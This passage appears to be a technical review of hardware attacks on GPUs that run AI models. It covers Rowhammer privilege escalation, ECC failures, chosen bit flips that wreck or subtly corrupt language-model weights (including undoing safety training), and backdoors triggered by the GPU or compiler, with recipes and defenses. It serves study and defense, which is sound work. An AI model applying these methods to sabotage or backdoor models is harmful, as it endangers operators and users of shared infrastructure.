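Each page table entry also contains a few bits that show whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the computer's main memory. An attacker who can edit entries can change these bits and then use the GPU to read and write main memory.

If the IOMMU is off, nothing checks these requests. *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* both reached the CPU's memory this way. That memory holds the operating system's record of which user is running each program. An attacker who changes one number in that record becomes root, the administrator account that controls the whole machine.

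Turning the IOMMU on blocks this direct route, but the driver still has to share some main memory with the GPU. *GPUBreach* wrote false values into this shared memory. The driver used them without checking them properly and wrote outside its own buffers. Because the driver runs with the operating system's privileges, the researchers could use these writes to gain root access.

The IOMMU is still worth turning on because an attacker then needs driver flaws as well as bit flips, and NVIDIA can fix the driver with an update. However, the IOMMU protects only main memory, so the attacker can still read and change everything on the GPU, including other users' prompts and weights.

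Many computers seem to run without this protection. According to *GPUThor*, the IOMMU is commonly disabled on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that it is off by default in the BIOS, the settings a computer loads when it starts.

### One, two and three wrong bits

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data, and the memory controller uses them to find and repair errors. The attacks up to and including *GPUBreach* assume that ECC is off, as it usually is on these cards. *GPUBreach* found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 or A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

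The simplest code that behaves like the one on these GPUs stores every bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. Any other combination contains an error, and the controller changes it to whichever valid combination is closer. If the correct value is 0000, the outcomes are as follows.

| Wrong bits | What the controller reads | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Changes it to 0000 | Correct data |
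| Two | 0011 | Reports an error, since 0000 and 1111 are equally close | Data lost |
| Three | 0111 | Changes it to 1111 | Wrong data, reported as repaired |

When three bits are wrong, the controller changes the only bit that was still right. The program then receives a 1 instead of a 0 and cannot detect the error.

NVIDIA's code uses far fewer check bits than this one, adding one byte of them to every 16 bytes of data. NVIDIA does not publish the details, so the researchers inferred them from errors. For instance, the A6000 sometimes repaired two wrong bits in the same 32 bytes, which suggests each half has its own check byte.

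ECC works well when flips are rare, because two of them almost never fall within the same 16-byte block. The four banks that *GPUThor* tested on the A6000 contain about 33.6 million of these blocks. If 22 flips fall among them at random, the chance that any two share a block is about 1 in 140,000. With 57,247 flips, the expected number of pairs is about 49, and *GPUThor* found 53. The number of pairs increases with the square of the number of flips, so a defense that seemed effective against *GPUHammer* can fail against a stronger attack on the same card.

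### What happened with ECC on

The researchers then turned ECC on and hammered four banks of the A6000, which took about a day per bank. They recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one case of silent data corruption.

Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. *GPUThor* estimates that a persistent attacker causing about one error per hour could keep a cloud server offline for about five and a half hours a day. A company running a language model on the card would lose all the conversations in the card's memory each time. The researchers did not try this on a live service.

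Repeated errors can also make a card count as defective. After each detected error, the GPU retires the damaged row and replaces it with a spare. Each bank has eight spares, and a ninth error marks the card as eligible for replacement under warranty. The A6000 reached this point within 18 hours. A dishonest owner could cause these errors on purpose to get a working card replaced.

The attacker can do more than cause crashes, because running kernels can still use the wrong data for about 10 milliseconds after an error is detected. If that data is a page table entry, the GPU uses it to translate addresses. The controller often changes a few more bits when it tries and fails to repair the error. It changes the same bits each time, so the attacker can work out in advance where the damaged entry will point.

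Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in places that suited an attack on page tables. The researchers used the 10 milliseconds to reach main memory and give their program root access, which took less than one millisecond. They still had root access after the GPU crashed. The attack worked only with the IOMMU off, because the method from *GPUBreach* for bypassing it takes too long. It also required the attacker to know already where the operating system keeps the record to be changed, which earlier research has found through side channels.

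The silent corruption was more useful to the attacker because the GPU counted it as a repaired error and kept running, so the attack had no time limit. The researchers were able to follow the method from *GPUBreach* and gain root access with the IOMMU on.

The researchers tested the takeover with ECC enabled only on the A6000, though some press accounts say it works on all four vulnerable cards. They rented the A4000, A4500 and A5000 from a cloud company that did not let them turn ECC on, so the evidence for these three cards is indirect. With ECC off, all three had pairs of flips within 16 bytes, and the A5000 also had two groups of three. The takeover would probably work on the A5000, which had far more pairs than the A6000. The evidence is much weaker for the A4000 and A4500, which had 13 and 15 pairs in four banks.

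Even on the A6000, an attack with ECC on is slow. The attacker cannot trigger errors freely to find the useful ones, because the GPU would retire the rows. During their count, the researchers prevented this with a maintenance tool that an ordinary user could not normally run. For the takeover, they located the weak bits one at a time, without setting off two together. The search took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. The route that works with the IOMMU on also depends on a single corruption. Those four banks make up only about 1% of the card, so there are probably more elsewhere, but one event is too little to estimate how many.

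### What the defenses cost

NVIDIA recommends turning ECC on. On GDDR6 cards, this takes up 6.25% of the memory, since there is one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. An A6000 loses 3 GB of its 48 GB, which would hold the key-value cache for about 23,000 tokens in the invented model from the first section. ECC also slows programs by up to 10%. Hu and colleagues cite a loss of up to 12% in memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of decoding, so language models may be among the programs that slow down most.

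The overhead of ECC is reasonable for a card that runs strangers' programs. *GPUThor* shows that ECC can fail, but it still repairs the great majority of flips. It lengthens an attack from about a minute to several days, and a careless attacker will crash the card and attract attention. Someone who runs only trusted programs on their own workstation gains less from ECC.

ECC also helps administrators detect hammering, because the GPU counts the errors it repairs and the rows it retires, and a sudden rise in either count is suspicious. However, the count of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and silent corruption does not cause the GPU to retire a row. Attackers can also use ECC to find weak bits, because unprivileged users can read the count of repaired errors, and the researchers' attack program could detect repairs when a kernel took 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5.

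A stronger code would correct more wrong bits per block. *GPUThor* suggests Chipkill, which IBM developed for servers. It would need more check bits or more memory traffic than the present code, and nobody has measured how much this would slow a GPU. Newer memory, such as HBM3 and GDDR7, already corrects some errors inside the chip, but researchers have broken similar protection in DDR5, the current standard for CPU memory. Any code can correct only a limited number of errors, and improvements in hammering have so far increased the number of flips much faster than manufacturers have strengthened the codes.

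Preventing the flips would be better. Decoys defeat TRR because it tracks only a few rows at a time. With per-row activation counting, the memory chip keeps a separate count for every row. When a count gets too high, the chip signals the memory controller to pause so that the chip can refresh the neighboring rows. Decoys would not work against this, because opening one row does not hide another row's count. The limit would have to be well below the 8,500 rounds that were enough to flip bits in *GDDRHammer*, and low enough to allow for weaker cells that nobody has found yet.

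Counting has its own drawbacks. An A6000 would need a count for each of its roughly 25 million rows, while all its TRR lists together have room for about 6,000. The chip would also have to update a count every time it opened a row, and the overhead of this on GPUs is unknown. Owners could not add counting to existing cards, because it requires new memory chips and controllers. It might also leak information. *Not So Refreshing* found such a leak in Refresh Management, a simpler defense that counts openings for a whole bank, and pauses that depend on a single row could reveal at least as much. Such a leak would still be much less serious than an attacker with root access.

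For existing cards, a change to the driver may be the most practical step. Hu and colleagues recommend keeping page tables physically apart from users' data, so that an attacker can't open a row next to a page table. They found that ordinary page tables for the whole A6000 need less than 1 MB, so the separation should waste little memory. The driver would have to account for the hidden order of the rows, or it might leave the gap in the wrong place. It could also place page tables at random, since the published attacks depend on predicting their locations. Neither change would prevent bit flips in other data, so an attacker could still damage the weights of a model that shares the card.

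## What a flipped bit does to a model

An attacker who can flip bits in GPU memory may target a model's weights instead of the page tables. Most flips among billions of weights change nothing a user would notice, but a single flip in the wrong place can turn every answer into nonsense. The damage depends on which weight the flip hits, which bit of that weight, and the weight's number format.

### Three ways to store a weight

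FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits per weight, in a form of scientific notation. The first bit gives the sign, the next few (the exponent) give a power of two, and the rest (the mantissa) give a multiplier between 1 and 2:

value = ± multiplier × 2^(exponent − bias)

FP16 has 5 exponent bits, 10 mantissa bits and an exponent bias of 15. BF16 has 8 exponent bits, 7 mantissa bits and an exponent bias of 127, so it covers a much wider range of values with less precision.

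A weight of 2⁻⁶, about 0.0156, has a stored exponent of 9 in FP16, or 01001 in binary, because the format adds 15 to the actual exponent. If the top bit of the stored exponent flips, it becomes 11001, or 25, and the weight becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024. BF16 adds 127 instead, so the stored exponent is 121, or 01111001. The same flip turns it into 249, and the weight becomes 2¹²², a number with 37 digits.

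The top exponent bit matters much more than the others. It is 0 in every number smaller than 2, which includes nearly all weights, so flipping it almost always makes the weight enormous. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon et al., 2026) shows that a flip in the mantissa changes a BF16 value by at most half its size, and that a flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent only shrinks the value toward zero.

The 8-bit integer format, INT8, stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, which the software multiplies by a scale shared among many weights. With a scale of 0.001, a weight of 0.016 is stored as 16, or 00010000. Flipping the top bit changes the stored number to −112, so the weight becomes −0.112. One flip can change the stored number by at most 128, and the result always stays within the format's range.

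### From one weight to the whole answer

A layer computes each of its outputs by multiplying thousands of inputs by weights and adding the results. With 4,096 weights of about 0.0156 in magnitude and inputs of about 1, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum is typically around 1. If a flipped bit changes one weight to 1,024, the sum jumps to about 1,000. The model adds this output to a running total that all later layers use, and attention can spread the error to other tokens. Many layers also divide a token's numbers by their overall size, so one huge number shrinks the others to nearly zero.

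*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) compared bit positions by simulating errors in the calculations of FP16 language models, not in their stored weights. A Phi model answered 62.8% of yes-or-no questions correctly with the top exponent bit flipped, compared with 80.5% to 92.9% with other bits flipped. The study also found BF16 more vulnerable than FP16, as the 2⁻⁶ example would suggest.

A bit flip in one expert can break a mixture-of-experts model, even though each expert processes only some of the tokens. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) describes a flip in Qwen3-30B-A3B, in an expert that handled only 4.14% of the tokens in an example. The model's accuracy fell to 0%, and its answer was gibberish from the first word. The expert had processed some of the prompt's tokens, so the damage presumably reached the key-value cache, which the model reads when it generates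 each later token.

### Real flips in five image classifiers

*GPUHammer* tested this kind of damage with real flips on an A6000, with ECC off. Lin and colleagues attacked five image classifiers with FP16 weights (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3), but no language models. A single flip cut the classifiers' accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, to about 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories.

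Those figures are the worst of 50 attempts per network, which took about half an hour. Each attempt placed a different weight on the same weak memory cell. Every FP16 weight takes up two bytes, so a given cell always holds the same bit position of whichever weight is there. Two of the four cells tested held the top exponent bit, and with one of them, it took eight attempts on average to destroy nearly all of a network's accuracy. Flips in the other two cells, which held mantissa bits, never lowered accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

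A flip in either of the two harmful cells would also change the top exponent bit of a BF16 weight, which is in the same position as in FP16. In an INT8 weight, it would change the value by 64 steps. In FP32, none of the flips that Lin and colleagues found hit the top exponent bit, so they did little damage.

### Random flips in language models

Memory also fails without an attacker. Ko and colleagues cite a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s in which uncorrectable memory errors caused 72 interruptions, or one every 18 hours on average. To see what such errors do if they reach a model, the researchers simulated random bit flips in the BF16 weights and intermediate results of two language models and an image classifier.

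Llama-3.1-8B began to lose accuracy at one error per 10 billion bits. At one per billion, it did no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test in all 100 trials. ResNet-50, the classifier, withstood error rates roughly 100 to 1,000 times higher. Size may explain most of this gap, although Ko and colleagues suggest that the design of language models makes them more fragile. Llama-3.1-8B has about 300 times as many weights as ResNet-50, so the same error rate produces about 300 times as many flips. Counting only flips in the weights, Llama began to lose accuracy at about 13, and some of the ResNet-50 trials failed at about four. Thirteen random flips have a 57% chance of hitting at least one top exponent bit.

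INT8 models survive far more random damage. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) simulated flips in OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of 3 per 10,000 bits, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. The model stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials. In 26 of them, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose above 100, and the worst trial reached 6,442. The researchers traced some of these failures to a single bit, so even an INT8 model has a few bits that can cause failure when flipped.

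### Flips chosen to do harm

An attacker with a copy of the model can look for those positions in advance. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) calculated which flips would harm a model most, among those that kept the weight within its layer's normal range. They simulated all the flips. The table shows their results on MMLU, a test with four possible answers per question.

| Model | BF16 accuracy, before and after one flip | Damaging single flips found, BF16 | INT8 accuracy, before and after | Damaging single flips found, INT8 |
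|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% → 0% | 8 | 63% → 0% | 2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% → 0% | 53 | 48% → 0% | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% → 0% | 15 | 71% → 0% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% → 0% | 38 | 67% → 5% | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% → 0% | 40 | 79% → 8% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% → 0% | 52 | 69% → 0% | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% → 0% | 22 | 64% → 4% (five flips) | None |

Guessing would score 25%, so a score of 0% suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. The scores come from only 100 questions and the most damaging of three runs. The flips found with MMLU did less damage on ARC-Easy, another multiple-choice test, where Llama fell from 79% to 32% and Qwen3-8B from 83% to 41%.

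The choice of bit matters much more than the number of flips. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 500 flipped sign bits left Qwen-1.8B with 94% accuracy at judging whether a text was positive or negative. They reduced the same model's accuracy to 0% with one flip.

INT8 offers less protection than the table suggests, because the table's last two columns cover only the integer weights. Software that converts a model to INT8 often leaves some small sets of numbers in a 16-bit format. When the attacker could also flip bits in those numbers, one flip was enough for all seven models, including Gemma 3.

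Total failure is easy to notice, so other researchers have looked for subtler damage. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) made models give chosen false answers to two questions. Qwen3-8B, for instance, named William Henry Harrison as the first American president and Chimborazo as the highest mountain. This took three flips in BF16 and four in INT8. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B needed seven in either format, and Llama 3.1 8B needed 14 in BF16 and 13 in INT8. The damaged models solved 65% to 85% of a set of math problems and correctly answered 36% to 52% of a set of trivia questions. The comparison lists no scores for the undamaged models, so it is hard to tell how much the flips harmed other answers.

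*TFL* also tested real memory, though not a GPU's, and found about 5.5 million weak bits in a computer with 8 GB of DDR3. An 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 GB in BF16 and would not have fit, so the accuracy figures presumably come from flips made in software.

*SilentStriker* (2025) describes flips that leave a model's language fluent but make its answers wrong, so users may mistake the damage for ordinary errors. *BitHydra* (2025) made models produce very long answers, which raises the cost of running them. Guo and colleagues also cite research showing that a few flips can undo a model's safety training.

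### Matching a weak cell to a sensitive weight

Whether these attacks transfer to another chip depends on which positions in the model are sensitive and which memory cells are weak, and these two factors vary separately.

The positions of the sensitive bits depend on the model and its number format. Every copy of Llama 3.1 8B in BF16 has the same ones, whether it runs on an A6000 or an H100, so an attacker who finds them on one machine can use the list on any other. Many of Llama's sensitive bits are in one early layer, while Gemma 3's cluster in layers 11 to 17. Protecting only the most sensitive part of a model may not be enough. When Guo and colleagues excluded that part of Llama's early layer from their search, they still found 18 damaging flips elsewhere.

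Each memory chip has its own weak cells. They stay in the same place when the operator loads a different model, but an attacker has to find them again on every card, even on cards of the same type.

A precise attack works only if the right bit of a sensitive weight lands on a weak cell, and that cell flips in the right direction. This is unlikely to happen by chance. *GPUThor* flipped about one bit in 75,000 on its A6000. If Llama's 52 damaging bits were scattered at random over such memory, the chance that at least one fell on a weak cell would be about 1 in 1,400. At the rate *GPUHammer* achieved, it would be about 1 in 10 million. Attacks like *TFL*, which need several particular flips at once, are even less likely to work by chance.

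Attackers can improve these odds by influencing where the victim's data is stored in memory. *GPUHammer* relied on memory-management software that immediately reuses freed memory, so the attacker could free a chosen piece just before the victim needed one. Lin and colleagues suggest delaying or randomizing this reuse, although doing so may increase memory use.

Crude sabotage needs much less precision. *GPUHammer* did not search for sensitive weights, and it cites an earlier simulation in which almost half the weights in an image classifier could cause serious damage if their top exponent bit flipped. An attacker who has taken over the GPU's page tables can write to any weight directly, without needing a weak cell beneath it. Lists of sensitive positions from simulations would then be useful on any card where that takeover works.

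### Checking and reloading the weights

One defense is for the operator to calculate a checksum, a short number derived from the data, for each block of weights when loading the model, then recalculate it later and compare the two. A suitable checksum changes if any single bit in the block flips. The original checksums must be stored where the attacker cannot write, so GPU memory is a poor place for them.

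An L4 can read 16 GB of weights in about 53 milliseconds, so checking them for flipped bits once a minute would take about 0.1% of its time, provided that the calculation keeps up with the memory. *SilentStriker* argues that scanning billions of weights takes too much computation, and *BitHydra* warns that detecting flips can slow language models substantially, but both claims seem too pessimistic for occasional checks. Checking before every token would roughly halve decoding speed for a single user. With one check per minute, users might receive damaged answers for up to a minute.

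A simpler defense is to limit every weight to the normal range for its layer. This would catch the weight that jumped to 1,024, but *SBFA* deliberately chose flips that stay within the range. In *BitHydra*, limiting the weights did almost nothing to protect Qwen1.5 and Llama 3. It helped DeepSeek-R1 a little, reducing the share of answers that ran to the maximum length to 79%.

Reloading the weights from a clean copy repairs the damage even if nobody has noticed it. At 25 GB per second, a realistic PCIe speed, copying 16 GB takes about 0.6 seconds. But if the weights return to the same place in memory, they sit on the same weak cells and the attacker can repeat the attack, so the operator should also change their location. Some mixture-of-experts systems already do something similar when they move experts in and out of memory to save space, and *SilentStriker* notes that this makes lasting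 damage harder to cause.

Both defenses protect only the weights. The altered library instruction in *GPUBreach* ruined five image classifiers whose weights were all still correct, so a checksum of the weights would not have detected the change. Lin and colleagues also found that running times changed by less than 7%. Operators would also have to check the GPU's program code, which ordinary users cannot read.

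The key-value cache needs its own checks. When requests begin with the same text, such as standard instructions, many services compute the cache for that text once and share it among the requests. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) simulated single flips in these shared blocks on two models with 8 billion weights. The flips silently changed the answers to requests that used the block, and continued to do so for as long as the block stayed in memory. In a test, a checksum caught all 120 faults with no false alarms and negligible slowdown, and limited the damage to one batch of requests.

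Other researchers build the protection into the weights. *SILK* (2026) hides authentication checks in 4-bit weights and verifies them as the chip reads the model. This raised average perplexity by less than 0.4% and needed 0.2% extra data. *SANAI* (2026) stores error-correcting information inside INT8 weights without using more memory. At a simulated random error rate of 8%, it kept the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B at 8.32, compared with about a million without protection.

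*RangeGuard* instead uses the GPU's existing check bits to record the approximate size of each number rather than its exact bits. If 0.0156 turns into 1,024, the memory controller detects the change and substitutes a typical value from the original range. In simulations, Llama-3.2-1B kept working at one error per million bits, while most unprotected trials failed at one per billion. The method requires a new memory controller, so it cannot protect existing cards. It also ignores flips that leave a number in the same range. Ko and colleagues simulated random errors, not flips that an attacker had chosen to go unnoticed.

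## Attacks that exploit numerical differences between chips

A model can give different answers on two GPUs even when every bit of its weights is correct. The GPUs round their calculations slightly differently, so a different answer can get the highest score. This usually happens by accident, but someone who alters a model before the victim downloads it can choose which input gets a wrong answer and on which GPU.

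### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round after every addition, and the total can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a number format with no value between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and then adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

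A GPU adds thousands of numbers by splitting them into groups that threads add in parallel. Software libraries contain many kernels for the same multiplication, with different groupings, and choose one that suits the chip. The grouping affects rounding, so two chips can give different results for the same calculation. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a 100-by-100 table in which every number is 0.01. The squares of these 10,000 numbers should add up to 1, but an A100 gives about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. FP32 numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the A100 is off by one step and the H100 by 16.

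### Separating the chip from its software

Some of the difference comes from the chip itself. A GPU's ordinary cores follow a standard that fixes how each operation rounds, so they produce the same bits in every generation if they perform the same operations in the same order. Tensor cores, which are faster units for multiplying matrices, do not follow this standard. NVIDIA has not documented how they round intermediate sums, and researchers have found differences between Ampere, Ada and Hopper. Two GPUs can therefore produce different results even when they run the same kernel.

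Much of the numerical difference between chips arises because software libraries choose different kernels (GPU programs) for different chips. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven matrix multiplications in FP32 on an A100, an L40S and an H100. With NVIDIA's library, none of the seven gave the same bits on all three GPUs, though two of the GPUs sometimes agreed, which the researchers attribute to the library choosing the same kernel for both. They then wrote kernels that avoid tensor cores and always add in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices. With these kernels, all seven multiplications gave identical results across the three GPUs.

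Those choices are not always stable. Some software tries several kernel settings and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran such a search for nine multiplications, only three got the same settings on all three GPUs. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the settings for one of the nine.

A difference in the input can also look like a hardware effect. Llama 3.2's standard prompt format includes the current date. When tests ran over two calendar days, the change of date caused up to 37.6% of answers to differ between GPUs whose answers would otherwise have matched. Cooper and colleagues had to hold the date constant before they could measure other differences.

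### How a language model's answers diverge

Even when a model always picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling randomly, a rounding difference can change its choice if two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the model picked "have" instead. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer can differ too.

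Yuan and colleagues tested four language models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On one set of math problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave diverging answers to more than 90% of problems in BF16 and to 2.2% in FP32. On a harder test with only 30 problems, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, which is fewer than three problems. The other models varied by 1.7 to 4.6 points on that test. These figures do not separate the effect of the chip from the effects of batch size and the number of GPUs.

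Cooper and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion weights in BF16, using one GPU at a time and keeping the software and batch size the same. Depending on the model and the test, 31% to 100% of problems got different answers on at least two of the three GPUs. Repeated runs on the same GPU also differed in up to 25% of comparisons, because requests ended up in different batches.

They also measured how close the tokens' scores were. A gap of 0.1 between the top two scores means that the first token is about 10% more likely than the second, and about 1% of tokens had a gap that small. In BF16, moving to another GPU changed the gap by a median of 0.063. For small gaps, the share of tokens with a gap below *x* was roughly 0.1 × *x*. About half the changes favor the second token, which gives a rough estimate:

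chance that a token changes ≈ ½ × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.3%

At that rate, a 1,000-token answer has about a 96% chance of diverging somewhere. Calculating in FP32 reduces the typical change to between 0.00002 and 0.00004, which lowers that chance to 0.1% or 0.2%. Greater precision makes divergence proportionally rarer but never rules it out.

This is harmless for most users, because a near-tie means the model rated both tokens about equally. But an attacker can create a near-tie where one of the two answers is wrong.

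### A backdoor triggered by the GPU

A backdoor is behavior that someone hides in a model and that appears only under certain conditions. Attackers usually activate it by adding a trigger to the input, such as a small patch on an image. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, the trigger is instead the GPU that the model runs on.

Suppose a company tests an image classifier on an A40 and then uses it on H100s. An attacker who knows this publishes an altered model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and the company downloads it. The model labels every test image as expected on the A40, including one the attacker has chosen, but mislabels that image on the H100. If someone investigates the error by rerunning the image on the A40, the model labels it correctly. The attacker doesn't need to run a program on the company's machines.

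Here, the attacker wants the backdoor to fail on the test machine, so a clean result there is no evidence that the model is safe on the production GPU. This differs from the other attacks described so far, where failure on a second chip benefits that chip's owner.

Möller and colleagues build the backdoor in two steps. They first retrain the model on one GPU to bring the chosen image close to a decision boundary, the point at which the model switches from one label to another. The training tries to minimize three things at once:

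loss = α × gap between the two highest scores + β × lead of any wrong label over the correct one + γ × squared change in the weights

The first term brings the two labels close to a tie, the second keeps the correct label on top, and the third limits changes to the model's behavior on other images. The numbers α, β and γ weight the three terms.

After this step, the two GPUs often still give the same label. Ordinary training cannot adjust the rounding differences between them, so the researchers use trial and error. They make 256 slightly different copies of the model and look for one on which the GPUs disagree. In half of the copies, they rearrange the weights so that the GPU adds the numbers in a different order, which leaves the exact mathematical result unchanged. In the other half, they flip five bits in the weights by editing the model directly, so they do not need Rowhammer. If no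 copy works, they repeat both steps, up to six times.

On a vision transformer, an image model that uses many of the same kinds of layers as a language model, the first step alone succeeded in 56% of attempts. Also rearranging the weights raised the success rate to 90%, flipping bits instead raised it to 94%, and doing both raised it to 96%.

### Results on five NVIDIA devices

The researchers tested three image classifiers on five devices, one of which was a MIG partition of an A100. They attacked each pair of devices 100 times, with a randomly chosen image each time. The table shows the success rates in FP32, averaged over each device's four pairs.

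| Device | Generation | Die | Vision transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Hopper | GH100 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| A100 | Ampere | GA100 | 98% | 75% | 100% |
| A100, MIG partition | Ampere | GA100 | 98% | 75% | 100% |
| A40 | Ampere | GA102 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Quadro RTX 6000 | Turing | TU102 | 94% | 100% | 100% |

Both 75% figures are due to a single pair. The full A100 and its partition produced identical bits on ResNet-18, so there was no difference to exploit, while the attack succeeded every time on the other three pairs. Möller and colleagues report success above 94% for all remaining pairs, but some pairs with the vision transformer must have been slightly lower, since their averages of 94% varied by 6 points. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

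On the other two classifiers, the full A100 and its partition gave different results, even though they have the same type of die. The researchers attribute this to how MIG changes the model's runtime environment. A partition has fewer multiprocessors, so the library may also choose different kernels for it. An operator who tests a model on a full A100 and then runs it in a partition could therefore activate a backdoor without changing the type of GPU.

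FP32 did not stop the attack, although it makes accidental differences between GPUs much rarer. The attacker can bring the two scores so close together that even FP32's small rounding differences determine the label. In FP16 and BF16, the attack worked in nearly every attempt on devices that gave different results.

The attacker can also cause a wrong label on one chosen device and keep the correct label on all the others. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts with ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S. With the vision transformer, it worked in at least 90% of attempts when the target was the A100 or its partition, but in only 64% to 69% when the target was one of the other three devices.

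Adding images makes the attack harder, because the model has to keep each one near a boundary without losing accuracy elsewhere. The success rate fell as the number of images grew from two to five, but stayed above 50% for up to four. The researchers consider the attack ineffective beyond that. The attacker also has to get one of these exact images into the victim's system nearly unchanged. A new photograph of the same object would probably not work.

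### Whether it could work on a language model

Möller and colleagues' analysis of where the differences arise suggests that the method could apply to language models, although they did not test any. They ran the first layers of a model on one GPU, copied the intermediate result to another, and ran the remaining layers there. By moving the switching point, they could see how much each layer contributed to the change in label. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S, small differences built up over many layers.

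In the vision transformer examples that the researchers traced, most of the difference came from the first layer, a type that ordinary language models don't have. However, the attack was just as successful on some pairs of GPUs where this layer gave identical results and all the differences came from attention and linear layers, which also make up most of a language model. They conclude that the attack can work on any model whose results differ at all between the target devices.

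A language model that labels messages "safe" or "unsafe" would be a plausible target, since a single token decides the result. But the attacker would have to know the complete prompt, including any hidden instructions and the date. Random sampling would also weaken the backdoor, because the model would pick each of two nearly tied tokens about half the time, whichever GPU it ran on.

### Removing the backdoor

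The researchers tried several defenses on the models they had altered. Small amounts of random noise in the input had little effect, but the backdoors quickly stopped working once the noise exceeded about 1,000 rounding steps. For an FP32 value near 1, that is only about 0.0001, so the noise needed might be too small to affect accuracy. Changing the batch size was unreliable. The share of backdoors that still worked was close to 100%, 50%, 20% or zero, depending on the model and the pair of GPUs.

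The defenses in the table worked better. For the first, the researchers ran FP32 models with some calculations in a 16-bit format. For the others, they trained the models further on clean images.

| Backdoors that still worked | Vision transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some calculations in 16 bits | About 25% | About 10% | About 20% |
| One step of further training | 5.98% | 0.34% | 0.00% |
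| Three steps of further training | 0.62% | 0.22% | 0.00% |

Möller and colleagues recommend further training as a defense. One training step used only 256 images, so it takes little compute for a small image classifier, but training a large language model takes much more memory than running it. The company would also have to retest the model afterward. The backdoors in this test were not designed to survive further training, so a more careful attacker might do better.

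Another option is to make the GPUs produce matching results, as the A100 and its partition did on ResNet-18. Cooper and colleagues designed kernels that do this for a language model's linear layers, but their goal was reproducibility and they did not test the kernels against attacks. Attention results still differed slightly on the H100, which changed one token out of 381,426 in one set of tests. An attacker could in principle exploit that difference.

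The kernels run 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than an earlier FP32 method by Yuan and colleagues, but they don't use the tensor cores, which are the H100's main advantage. Without them, the smaller L40S ran most layers faster than the H100. Few companies are likely to accept the slowdown for every request, though it may be worthwhile when they need to check a suspicious answer.

### Backdoors triggered by software

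Changing the software on a single GPU can have a similar effect. Before deploying a model, developers often use a compiler to turn it into faster code for a particular chip. The compiler may combine several operations into one. For example, it can replace (0.1*x* + 0.3 − 0.1) / √1 with 0.1*x* + 0.2. The two formulas are mathematically equal, but rounding can make their results differ.

In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) used these differences to build models that behave normally until an unmodified compiler processes them. The attack adds a small patch to an image. The researchers adjust an early layer so that the patch pushes one of the layer's values just above zero in the compiled model but leaves it just below zero in the original, which discards negative values. They train the later layers to turn the tiny positive value into the label they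 want.

They tested six image classifiers with three compilers, on both a CPU and a GPU. The patch produced the attacker's label no more often than guessing would before compilation, and at least 96.6% of the time afterward. Four published backdoor detectors rated the uncompiled models about as clean as unaltered ones. The attack also worked 99% of the time on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, which they used to classify text and computer code. They did not test models that generate text.

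This backdoor is more flexible than the one by Möller and colleagues, because the patch works on almost any image. It is also harder to remove. Further training reduced its success rate from 100% to 24% on one ten-category classifier and 18% on another, still above the 10% expected from guessing.

Some of these backdoors worked with several compilers, but an attacker can restrict a backdoor to one compiler and one type of processor. One model produced the attacker's label 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on the GPU. The rate was no better than guessing with the same compiler on the CPU or with either of the other two compilers. Testing the original model, or a version compiled for a different processor, would not reveal this backdoor. Developers should therefore test the compiled version on the hardware they will use, although this finds the backdoor only if the test inputs include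 the patch.

Chen and colleagues also found natural triggers in 31 of the 100 popular Hugging Face models they tested. They searched for images that gave two labels almost exactly equal scores, then kept the parts of each image needed to make the label change after compilation. The resulting triggers were large, and nobody had planted them. The experiment mainly shows that ordinary models also have inputs on which rounding decides the answer.

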